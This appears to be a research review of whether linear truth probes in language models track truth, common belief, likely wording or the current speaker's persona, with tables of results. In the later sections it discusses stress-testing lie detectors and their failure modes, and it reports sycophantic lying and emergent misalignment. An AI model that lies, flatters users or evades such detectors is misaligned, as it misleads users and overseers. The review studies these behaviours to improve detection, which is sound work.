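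A model could still come to trust the astronaut because of a good record on other subjects, much as accurate figures for Venus and Mars could lead it to trust the minority that is right about Mercury. Answers with the 95 per cent tag likewise prevailed over answers that contradicted them. But the astronaut must be identifiable as the same source across many pages, which random tags guarantee and ordinary text does not. Popular myths must also be exceptions, because in a field where most writers copy the same mistakes, the careful source would have the worse record throughout.

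No experiment so far has separated the effect of independent checking from that of repetition in training text. A suitable one would give two sources the same number of supporting documents. One source's documents would report independent measurements, and the other's would copy a single guess. A model could in principle tell them apart, because independent measurements differ slightly in their figures and wording while copies match. But matching text is also easier to predict, so training might well favour the copied guess.

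## Whether the truth signal follows truth or common belief

Popular myths such as the one about the Great Wall are rare in the data that researchers use to train and test truth probes, and nearly every true statement in that data is also widely believed. A probe can therefore score very well by following common belief. Only statements on which truth and common belief differ can show whether it does.

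### What a high score leaves open

Suppose a test contains 1,000 statements, and truth and common belief agree on 950 of them. The other 50 are false statements that most people believe or true ones that most people reject. A probe that follows common belief perfectly gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. A probe that follows truth but makes random errors on 5 per cent of all statements also scores about 95 per cent, but it gets about 47 of the 50 right.

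A slightly higher score leaves nearly as much doubt. A probe with 97 per cent accuracy makes 30 errors in 1,000. Depending on where those errors fall, it could get as few as 20 of the 50 right, or 40 per cent, or as many as all 50. A probe is certain to be right about most of the 50 only if its overall accuracy is above 97.5 per cent.

It is better to score the 50 statements on which common belief is wrong separately. On those, a probe that follows belief scores 0 per cent, one that follows truth scores 100, and guessing scores about 50. The result also depends on the training statements. If truth and belief agree on all of them, the training labels don't determine which one the probe will follow, so its score on the 50 depends on how the model's activations are organised. If the training data includes popular mistakes labelled as false, the probe may learn to recognise them as a separate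 group. Its success would then show that the activations contain information about which claims are mistakes, but not that the model's general truth signal classifies them as false.

### Statements that separate truth from belief

Several kinds of statement can make up the 50, and each separates truth from a different rival.

| Kind of statement | Example | Truth differs from | Truth still goes with |
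|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconception | "Medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat" (false) | What many people believe | What reference works state |
| Superseded science | "Stress causes most stomach ulcers" (false) | What older texts state | What newer texts state |
| Expert finding that many people reject | "Approved genetically modified foods are as safe as other foods" (true, by expert consensus) | Popular opinion | Expert opinion |
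| Truth stated rarely | A village's population, recorded in one local register | What texts state often | What the one source states |

In every row, the claims labelled true are still the ones that some source supports, because researchers have to get their labels from somewhere. Sometimes the labels themselves record common belief. One of Marks and Tegmark's test sets has 4,450 claims that a language model wrote and people labelled. It includes only claims on which the labellers agreed, so a probe that followed common belief would do very well on it.

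Expert labels are better but also have limits. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) uses five policy topics on which expert opinion has been fairly stable, including vaccination and water fluoridation, and cautions that such a consensus may still be wrong. Labels also go out of date. According to *DISCO* (2025), the creators of TruthfulQA, the best-known test of misconceptions, removed outdated questions when they revised it. Rarely stated claims may have no label at all. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had models write encyclopedia articles from memory and compared a sample of the claims with Wikipedia and other web sources. These sources neither supported nor refuted 30.5 per cent of the sampled claims.

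As with textbook errors, no test can credit a probe for being right where the consensus is wrong and still uncorrected. If 5 of the 1,000 labels repeat an undiscovered scientific error, a probe that followed truth perfectly would score 99.5 per cent, while one that followed expert opinion would score 100 per cent. If someone later found the error, researchers could correct the labels and test a model whose training text ended before the discovery.

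### Misconceptions and TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA (2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as conspiracies and logical falsehoods. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used it to look for a truth signal in LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta. They joined each question to its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and trained a separate linear probe on each attention head, one of the many parallel parts of a layer's attention mechanism. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy. A probe that labelled every answer false would have scored about 56 per cent, the share of answers that were false.

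Li and colleagues then used these directions to change the model's answers. For each selected head, they added a fixed amount to its output before the model chose each new word:

new output = old output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the difference-of-means direction, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. The chosen settings were 48 heads and an α of 15. The table shows the results for two early chat models built on LLaMA. The third column is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful.

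| Model | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca with intervention | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna with intervention | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

Alpaca gave twice as many truthful answers without becoming much less informative, while some of Vicuna's gain came from saying less. Using a random direction barely changed LLaMA-7B's written answers, so the effect depended on the direction. The intervention changed what the models wrote far more than how they ranked answers. Multiple-choice accuracy, which requires the model to give a true answer a higher probability than any false one, rose by only 4 to 6 points. Gains on three other sets of questions were also small, between 1.5 and 4.7 points for LLaMA-7B.

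Li and colleagues inferred that training on text gives a model information about real-world truths even when its answers are false. They cited probes that were about 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers. But the probes judged finished answers, which is usually easier than producing them. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), whose full title ends "Mostly Not", computed a direction from fifty labelled answers. The direction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.693, better than the model's own probabilities but far from perfect.

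The wording of the answers is a more serious problem. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of TruthfulQA answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy on the revised version of the test. Negation helped most, because the right response to a question about a myth is often a denial. They also cite work by Chandak and colleagues, in which a small language model given only the answer options reached 83 per cent, about the same as Li and colleagues' best probe. That model could have used knowledge of the world, since many false answers are recognisable without the question. The six features contain no such knowledge, so at least part of a high score on TruthfulQA can come from style.

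Li and colleagues also trained their probes on TruthfulQA's own labels, so the probes learned from labeled examples of popular misconceptions. Their result is good evidence that a base model's activations carry information about which answers are misconceptions, but weak evidence that a general truth signal, found with undisputed facts, would classify those misconceptions as false.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared language models with the public on 28 items about autism. People answered 36.2 per cent of the items wrongly, and the models 44.8 per cent. The models did better than people on myths that scientific writing has widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, but worse on items about autistic people's feelings and abilities, such as the claim that they have no empathy. About a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person,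 which may have helped them. The study measured answers rather than activations, but the results are consistent with models rejecting a myth mainly when somebody has written down the correction.

### Truth and likely wording

A probe might detect only how probable a sentence's wording is, which is a simpler property than truth. True statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" tend to be probable text. Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the sentence false.

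They measured the correlation between whether a statement was true and the probability the model gave it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and −1 that they moved in opposite directions.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
| Cities, plain | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish words, plain | 0.95 |
| Spanish words, negated | −0.89 |

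A probe that followed probability would do well on the plain statements and worse than chance on the negated ones. To confirm this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 ordinary texts that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes were accurate on the plain Spanish statements but fell below chance on the negated ones, where false statements tended to be more probable than true ones. Probes trained on true and false statements about cities, both plain and negated, were much more accurate on the negated Spanish statements. The signal therefore reflects more than how probable the wording is.

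Common belief passes this test as easily as truth does:

| Statement | True? | Likely wording? | Commonly believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes, compared with other countries | No |
| Paris is not in Egypt. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A day on Mercury is longer than its year. | Yes | Probably not | No |

The first three rows separate truth from likely wording, but only the last separates it from belief. Few people ever write that Paris is not in Egypt, though nearly everybody would agree. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Bao and colleagues likewise suspect that probes capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. (A signal for what people of a past era believed may be separate again, since *When Role-playing,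 Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found it almost at right angles to the truth direction.)

### Facts that have changed

Outdated facts offer another way to separate truth from what texts state, because the date each fact changed is on record. For *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases in which one person replaced another in a post such as head of state, chief executive or coach. They asked four base models who held each post. In 53 to 54 per cent of cases, the models gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one.

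Sometimes the models had learned both names. Where a dated question could draw out the newer name with reasonable confidence, the models still favoured the older one in 4 to 10 per cent of cases when the question had no date. Adding a date recovered the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of these conflicts. Copying activations at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one reversed the answer in 72 to 85 per cent. A model can therefore store a correct answer that it does not favour. But probes could barely identify which questions had such a conflict, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66.

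Facts that change after a model's training text ends are a harder case, because the model cannot have read about the change. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested six chat models on 3,511 questions about office-holders and owners. Existing methods for detecting errors or uncertainty, including probes, hardly separated changed facts from unchanged ones (AUROC 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance).

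A probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained specifically for the task reached 0.80 to 0.93, along a direction almost at right angles to the one for correctness. The probe presumably detects the kind of fact that is likely to have changed, for example because a leader had already served for a long time. It beat a simple estimate based on how often such facts change. It is useful for deciding what to look up, but it only indicates that an answer may be out of date, not what the new answer is.

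### Mistakes that models take back

If the signal follows neither truth nor likely wording, it may follow the model's own judgement at the time. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this using only wrong answers that the model contradicted when questioned separately. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", but give a different city when asked separately where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia then let the model continue writing after the wrong answer to see whether it would retract it.

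The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On questions like this one, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26 per cent of them, Olmo 2 7B 13 per cent and Qwen 2.5 7B 11 per cent. On questions about the children of little-known parents, the figures were 15, 2 and 3 per cent.

Yang and Jia trained truth probes on three other question sets and applied them to these answers. The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. They rated many wrong answers as true, and the models did not retract them. Pushing the activations towards "false" at the last token of the answer made the models retract more than 70 per cent of all answers, including correct ones. Pushing them towards "true" cut retractions almost to zero.

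As with implanted facts, the probes seem to follow what a model currently treats as true, which can differ from the answer it gives when asked another way. A measure of uncertainty predicted retraction much less well, so the signal is not simply low confidence. Kumar and colleagues found a similar split after training models on invented documents. The truth direction favoured each model's invented world but still ranked ordinary true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.94.

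Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, also favour interpreting truth signals as beliefs. They applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions and found that large models did well on accuracy and use, and moderately on coherence. Training on varied data also gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. These results don't settle whether a model's "beliefs" follow truth or popular opinion, because a person can have coherent, useful beliefs and still believe a popular myth about the Great Wall. That depends on how a model comes to treat one of two competing claims as true.

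### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking articles contain claims that someone has checked. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) collected 20,871 of these claims from organisations that had signed an international code of principles. One example, from India, is the false claim that scribbling on banknotes makes them invalid. Of the claims with a clear verdict, 12,515 were false and 1,710 were true. The researchers asked three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 whether each claim was true, giving the date and country with each one.

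Bashlovkina and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims, because a model that always answered "No" would be right 88 per cent of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent.

| PaLM-2 size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 51% |
| S | 67% | 77% | 72% |
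| L | 83% | 77% | 80% |

The smallest model rejected almost every claim. Larger models matched the fact-checkers' verdicts more often, but the largest improved on the middle one only by accepting more true claims. Both accepted 23 per cent of the false ones.

Later studies do not consistently follow this trend. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), five models judged 61,514 claims in several languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73 per cent, but gave no verdict on 43 per cent of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64 per cent, while the larger 70B version scored 55 per cent. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the six ratings of the American fact-checker PolitiFact, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without a web search or extended reasoning, models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3,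 averaged over the six ratings, compared with at most 0.17 for random guessing. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when the prompt included summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

These scores are not comparable with PaLM-2's, because choosing between "Half True" and "Mostly True" is harder than answering yes or no. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The studies measure whether a model's answers match the fact-checkers' verdicts, which may have been in its training text. They do not show whether the activations separate the claims, and they do not compare checked claims with unchecked ones, since fact-checkers had examined every claim, true or false.

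### How an expert view could outweigh a popular one

A model can give different answers in different contexts, even if the popular view is more common overall. Suppose 1,000 passages mention a disputed fact. The expert answer appears in 90 of the 100 passages from reference works and 90 of the 900 from elsewhere, or 18 per cent overall. A model that can tell the two settings apart predicts best by giving the expert answer a probability of 90 per cent in reference works and 10 per cent elsewhere.

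Now suppose the model reads a bare factual sentence whose style suggests a 60 per cent chance that it comes from a reference work. The expert answer then gets a probability of

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The minority view prevails, although more than four in five passages reject it. Researchers usually apply truth probes to short, impersonal sentences like these, and this may tilt the results toward experts' views.

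Evidence from outdated facts supports this route, since giving a date often led the model to an answer it did not otherwise favour. But a poor cue can also work. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, adults in 24 countries trusted a scientist over a spiritual leader on obscure New Age statements, while models sided with the scientist only when the wording drew on physics. Models could likewise trust a popular claim more when it is phrased in technical language.

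A model might also reach the expert answer by combining undisputed facts. A model that has learned the lengths of Mercury's day and year, for example, can compare them, no matter how many people write that the day is shorter. This would be the strongest evidence that the signal follows truth rather than common belief, because the right answer need not appear anywhere in the text. The weak results for counting and longer sums suggest that the smaller models in those tests could not often combine facts this way while just reading a sentence.

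All of this depends on experts having written something down. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that scientists reject fringe work partly through knowledge they gain from long personal contact with other specialists. If they ignore a bad paper instead of answering it, the training text includes the paper, in fluent scientific prose, but no rebuttal. A model may then have no way to learn that experts dismissed it.

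A model can thus plausibly favour an expert view over a popular one that appears several times as often in its training data, if the experts' texts are recognisable or their claim follows from other well-supported facts. It is less certain that the truth signal matches the expert view in such cases, because none of these experiments trained a probe on undisputed facts and then tested it in a base model on misconceptions and corrections matched for wording and negation.

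## Whether the truth signal follows the speaker's point of view

A model may respond to a bare factual sentence as an expert would because the sentence reads like a reference work. If so, the truth signal may reflect what the current speaker would assert. In a chat model, that speaker is normally a helpful assistant that gives accurate answers.

This reading is consistent with the Persona Selection Model, a popular account of chat models. As *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises it, assistant training selects and refines one persona from the many that a model learned from text. The reading also fits the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues, which explains how text could produce a truth signal.

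A model can also represent several points of view at once. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used short stories whose main character may be mistaken about something. Linear probes could read both the character's belief and an all-knowing observer's belief from the activations, with some bias towards the observer. A truth probe might therefore pick up either belief.

Researchers test whether the truth signal follows the speaker's point of view by keeping the claim the same and changing the speaker. For example, a chat model might play a Ptolemaic astronomer, who believes the Earth is at the centre of the universe, while processing the sentence "The Sun travels round the Earth".

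| What the signal follows | As the ordinary assistant | As the astronomer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | False | False |
| The assistant's usual view | False | False |
| The current speaker's view | False | True |

Role-play can therefore show whether a signal follows the current speaker, but not whether it follows truth or the assistant's usual view.

### Historical characters and the beliefs of their time

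In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had chat models play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, another model wrote 120 false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that they would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, the signal should be higher for the first group only if it follows the speaker's view.

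The researchers trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied it to Llama 3.3 70B. When the model was not given a character, true statements accepted in the era averaged 0.41, false statements believed in the era averaged −1.10, and false statements rejected in the era averaged −0.97. The falsehoods that educated people once believed therefore did not score higher than the ones they rejected. A signal that tracked how often books of every period had stated a claim would probably have scored the old beliefs higher. However, a signal for present-day belief would give the same result as a signal for truth, because modern texts usually describe the old beliefs as mistakes.

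Next, the researchers induced the characters in several ways, including a prompt describing the character's identity, period and style, and light fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. With both methods, the model identified itself as the character in at least 98 per cent of answers to questions about who it was. But light fine-tuning moved false statements accepted in the character's era only 0.05 towards "true", on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. These statements ended up at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements accepted in that era.

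The fine-tuned model did not consistently defend those beliefs either, doing so 14 per cent of the time when a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree". It often backed down while staying in character. The probe's score helped predict which claims the model would defend. The defence rate was about 7 per cent for statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent for those scoring one standard deviation above.

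Heavier training had larger effects. Open Character Training teaches a model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers examined emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful medical advice makes a model malicious more generally.

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Later reasoning consistent with the claim |
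|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The movements are only roughly comparable. The figure for Open Character Training is the rise relative to the rejected falsehoods, while the figure for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible. In the misaligned model, false statements about ordinary facts moved by only 0.01, so the training did not make every falsehood look true.

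Prompting seems to have had a larger effect than light fine-tuning, for which the figure was 0.05. A character prompt lowered the probe's scores by 1.61 for true statements that the era accepted, 1.88 for falsehoods it rejected, and only 0.91 for its false beliefs. If these changes and the original scores come from the same layer, the gap between the accepted truths and the false beliefs shrank from 1.51 to 0.81. The truths would still score higher, but the signal would have moved part of the way towards the character's view. Some of this effect may not depend on the particular character, because in a related test, biographical facts about other historical characters had about three quarters of the effect of facts about the right one.

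Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate false statements that people of the era believed from those they rejected. The probe was 95.2 per cent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). Llama therefore has information about what people of an era believed that is distinct from its truth signal. This does not prove that the truth signal ignores the speaker. Every statement in both groups was false, so separating them did not require the truth direction.

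Another limit of the experiment is that the model, while in character, was reading claims in the user's message rather than making its own.

### True and false answers under the same prompt

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses answers that models wrote in character. The researchers used short prompts to create 15 "anti-factual" characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B and two Google chat models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, each answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. For example, when asked about the 1969 Moon landing, a conspiracy theorist character said the government had faked it, while the assistant said it was real.

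In these data, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising the prompt. To control for this, the researchers also put both answers after the character prompt. In this shared-prompt test, an AUROC near 1 means the probe ranks the assistant's answers higher, and one near 0 means it ranks the character's answers higher.

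Von Klinski and colleagues define a true answer as one that agrees with the model's "default belief", meaning the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question to measure this belief, and kept only questions on which the assistant agreed with the facts, to test whether a probe could recover knowledge the model had demonstrated. This definition suits a lie detector, since a false answer can mislead users whichever character the model is playing. But the assistant's belief matches the facts on all the remaining questions, so we can't tell from a high score which of the two the probe follows.

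### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Three further tests each set truth against one possible confounder.

- **Likelihood:** The prompt contains a quiz in which false answers earn points. After many rounds, the false answer to the next question is more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and states that the reply may agree or disagree with her. One reply gives 42 and the other 13.
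- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

In each test, a probe scores near 1 if it follows truth and near 0 if it follows the confounder. The researchers evaluated eight earlier probes, one in two versions, and a new probe of their own. The table shows the AUROCs of six of these probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

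| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard truth probe: bare factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, made by the assistant | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
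| Honest and deceptive answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe: statements by the assistant, plus answers that conflict with instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe that followed the character would score well below 0.5, so the standard truth probe's score of 0.607 does not mean that it does so. It does poorly even with separate prompts, and the main reason seems to be where it reads the activations. It learned from the last token of a bare statement. When the researchers kept the same training statements but switched to the token that marks the end of a chat message, its shared-prompt score rose to 0.898.

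The "Did you lie?" probe does lean towards the character's point of view, with a score of 0.328, plausibly because it reads the activations at the answer to that question, and a flat-earther who calls the Earth flat is not lying. On Gemma 4, its shared-prompt score was only 0.171, although it passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounders remain to be found.

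They also trained their new probe on "forced-opposite" questions. For example, they told the model always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled true. The false answer follows the instruction and is far more probable, so the probe cannot use obedience or probability as a substitute for truth. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising. The shared-prompt score of 0.976 is more informative because the probe's training data contained no anti-factual characters.

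The new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4 under the shared prompt. It was weakest on fictional characters, and its score on Gemma 3 fell to 0.693 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter. The researchers suggest that models may have learned facts about such richly described worlds in close connection with facts about the real world.

Probes trained on the same statements can behave differently across models. The probe trained on facts stated by the assistant scored 0.885 under the shared prompt on Llama but 0.215 on Gemma 4. On the persona-belief test it scored 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. When a probe's training data do not separate truth from the speaker's belief, its result can depend on how each model represents the two.

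### Conversations that reverse the signal

A single line of prompt may not be enough to make a model fully adopt a role. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They trained their first truth probe on simple yes-no questions with no earlier conversation. Its classifications reversed after a prompt declared that today was "opposite day" and gave a few examples of inverted answers. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data and labelled them by the real facts, much as in the forced-opposite questions.

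They used the improved probe to follow conversations in which the model gradually takes up an unusual position. In one, it discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other authors or models had written these conversations, and the researchers replayed them as if Gemma had taken part. At each stage, they added a question with its factual answer and then with its non-factual one, and calculated

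margin = Σ [ score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer) ]

A question adds 3 to the margin if its factual answer scores 2 and its non-factual answer scores −1, and it adds −3 if those scores are swapped.

The margin stayed positive throughout for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. Its share of correct answers fell from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general science questions. The chakra conversation is a better test of truth than the one about a model's consciousness, where the right answers are disputed.

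In a third conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The signal for the same questions swung back and forth as the model took each side, which is strong evidence that this probe followed the current speaker. Neither copy had learned anything new about the world between turns, so Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-playing rather than a lasting change in what the model knows.

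The model's role affected the signal more than the content of the text did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the signal, even though the model had supposedly written it. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The evidence covers only a few conversations, each with its own questions, so it does not show how often such reversals happen in ordinary use.

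### Context without a character

The truth signal can change for reasons unrelated to the speaker. Schouten and colleagues showed that irrelevant sentences can affect truth probes. In the base model Llama2-7B, with probes trained on statements without context, a string of random characters often changed the probe's output about as much as a relevant sentence did. Training on statements with context roughly halved this error. A character prompt can therefore change the signal simply by adding text before the statement, which is why controls such as another character's biography are useful.

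Relevant context also affects the truth signal. When the researchers pushed the activations for a supporting sentence towards "false" in Llama2-13B, another base model, the probability that the probe gave to the conclusion fell by around ten percentage points. If a passage describes four children playing in water, it is reasonable to treat "The children are wet" as true within that passage. A signal unaffected by such context would be a worse guide to what the text describes.

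Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the truth direction. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for a false response from those for a true one. They did this without context, to get a vector v₀, and with context, to get v₁. The angle between the two is

θ = arccos[ (v₀ · v₁) / (|v₀| |v₁|) ]

An angle of 180° would mean that true and false had swapped places.

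In four chat models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and smallest in the middle ones, but it never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a contradictory passage turned the direction 13 degrees more than an unrelated passage taken from another question, while an agreeing one turned it 10 degrees less.

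This is consistent with the text in the prompt competing with what the model has memorised. But a larger angle does not show that the model has adopted the passage's view, because the true response can still be on the "true" side of the original direction. The prompts also included an instruction to support or reject each statement, which may partly explain the difference between the activations.

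### Disputed political claims

The speaker's point of view might affect the truth signal more where the model's knowledge gives less clear guidance. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth probes on uncontroversial facts from Wikipedia, with no persona assigned to the model. They then told chat models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican from the United States, and applied the probes to 360 statements on 12 disputed topics, including climate change and election integrity. The probes' truth ratings tended to be higher for statements that fit the persona's politics.

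The personas also changed how the models related other concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, whether a word leaned towards "liberal" or "conservative" had almost no correlation with whether it leaned towards "good" or "bad" (0.02). With the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), while with the conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" (0.79).

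The political statements are poor test cases for truth. Kozlowski and colleagues labelled each one by the side they expected to agree with it, not by whether it was correct, and opinions on such topics often mix facts with values. They also read the activations just before the model replied, when it may already have been preparing a response in character. Their result is still good evidence that a probe trained on ordinary facts can follow the speaker's point of view on controversial subjects.

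### Why some probes follow the speaker

The results conflict less once the probes' training data, the kind of claim and the depth of the role are set side by side.

| What the probe learned from | Test | What the signal did |
|---|---|---|
| Bare facts | Historical characters | Kept era truths above era beliefs, but moved partly towards the character |
| Honest and deceptive answers, then "Did you lie?" | Anti-factual characters | Leaned towards the character |
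| Facts, plus forced-opposite answers | Anti-factual characters | Kept to the assistant's usual view |
| Facts, plus opposite-day answers | Long conversations in a role | Reversed on the topic of the conversation, but not on general facts |
| Uncontroversial facts | Political personas | Leaned towards the persona on disputed claims |

Training data affect how well the probes work. Adding forced-opposite questions to the facts stated by the assistant raised the shared-prompt score on Llama, and most of the gain remained when the researchers left out the added topic of chemical elements. The gap between the two probes was far larger on Gemma 4. Probes trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest had more trouble, probably because following an instruction and telling the truth were correlated in their data.

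Training data cannot be the whole explanation. Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on true answers that went against the instructions, and they used Gemma 3 27B, one of the models on which the forced-opposite probe worked. Their probe still reversed. It read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" rather than at the end of the message, which may have mattered. The conversations were also longer, and the model had apparently already defended the unusual claims itself.

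Applying the forced-opposite probe to the chakra conversation would help to separate these explanations. If its readings still matched the facts, the earlier reversal would be a fault of the earlier probe. If they reversed too, a long role would have changed the signal in a way that a one-line prompt does not. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and leave longer conversations for later work.

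For well-known facts and lightly adopted roles, the activations usually still contain the assistant's view, and a carefully trained probe can recover it. They also contain the character's view, which a probe may pick up instead if it is trained carelessly. The evidence for a speaker-independent signal is much weaker on disputed topics or after a long conversation in a role.

### Whether the assistant's view comes from text

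All the role-play experiments used chat models, which were trained on human judgements as well as text. The forced-opposite probe might therefore have detected a point of view that people helped to create. If so, the results would be weak evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

Comparisons of base and chat models suggest that the truth direction forms before post-training turns a model into an assistant. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the direction was very similar in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They could also use the base version's direction to change whether the chat version judged statements to be true. By contrast, the direction linked to refusing harmful requests differed between the two versions. When the researchers copied activations carrying a fact from a base model into its chat version,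 the chat version could nearly always use them.

Assistant training changes how models respond to other people's views. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions where the prompt included someone's opinion. The base version already had the mechanism for agreeing with that opinion. Later training barely changed how the model retrieves answers, but it strengthened the components that carry the stated opinion. Schouten and colleagues similarly found that, in the later layers of OLMo-7B, the chat version tended more than the base version to treat earlier assertions as true, even when this conflicted with its own evaluation.

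*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related change for sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on other kinds of truthfulness detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the figure fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so assistant training made the truth signal generalize less well to sycophantic lies.

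The assistant's view of simple facts therefore probably comes largely from text. But text alone does not make the assistant the default speaker, because a base model learns to continue the work of astronomers, astrologers and flat-earthers, and next-word prediction does not single out any of them as the model's own voice. Developers choose the reliable speaker for a chat model. When researchers probe a base model, their true and false labels may have a similar effect by fitting the probe to the view of authors who are usually right.

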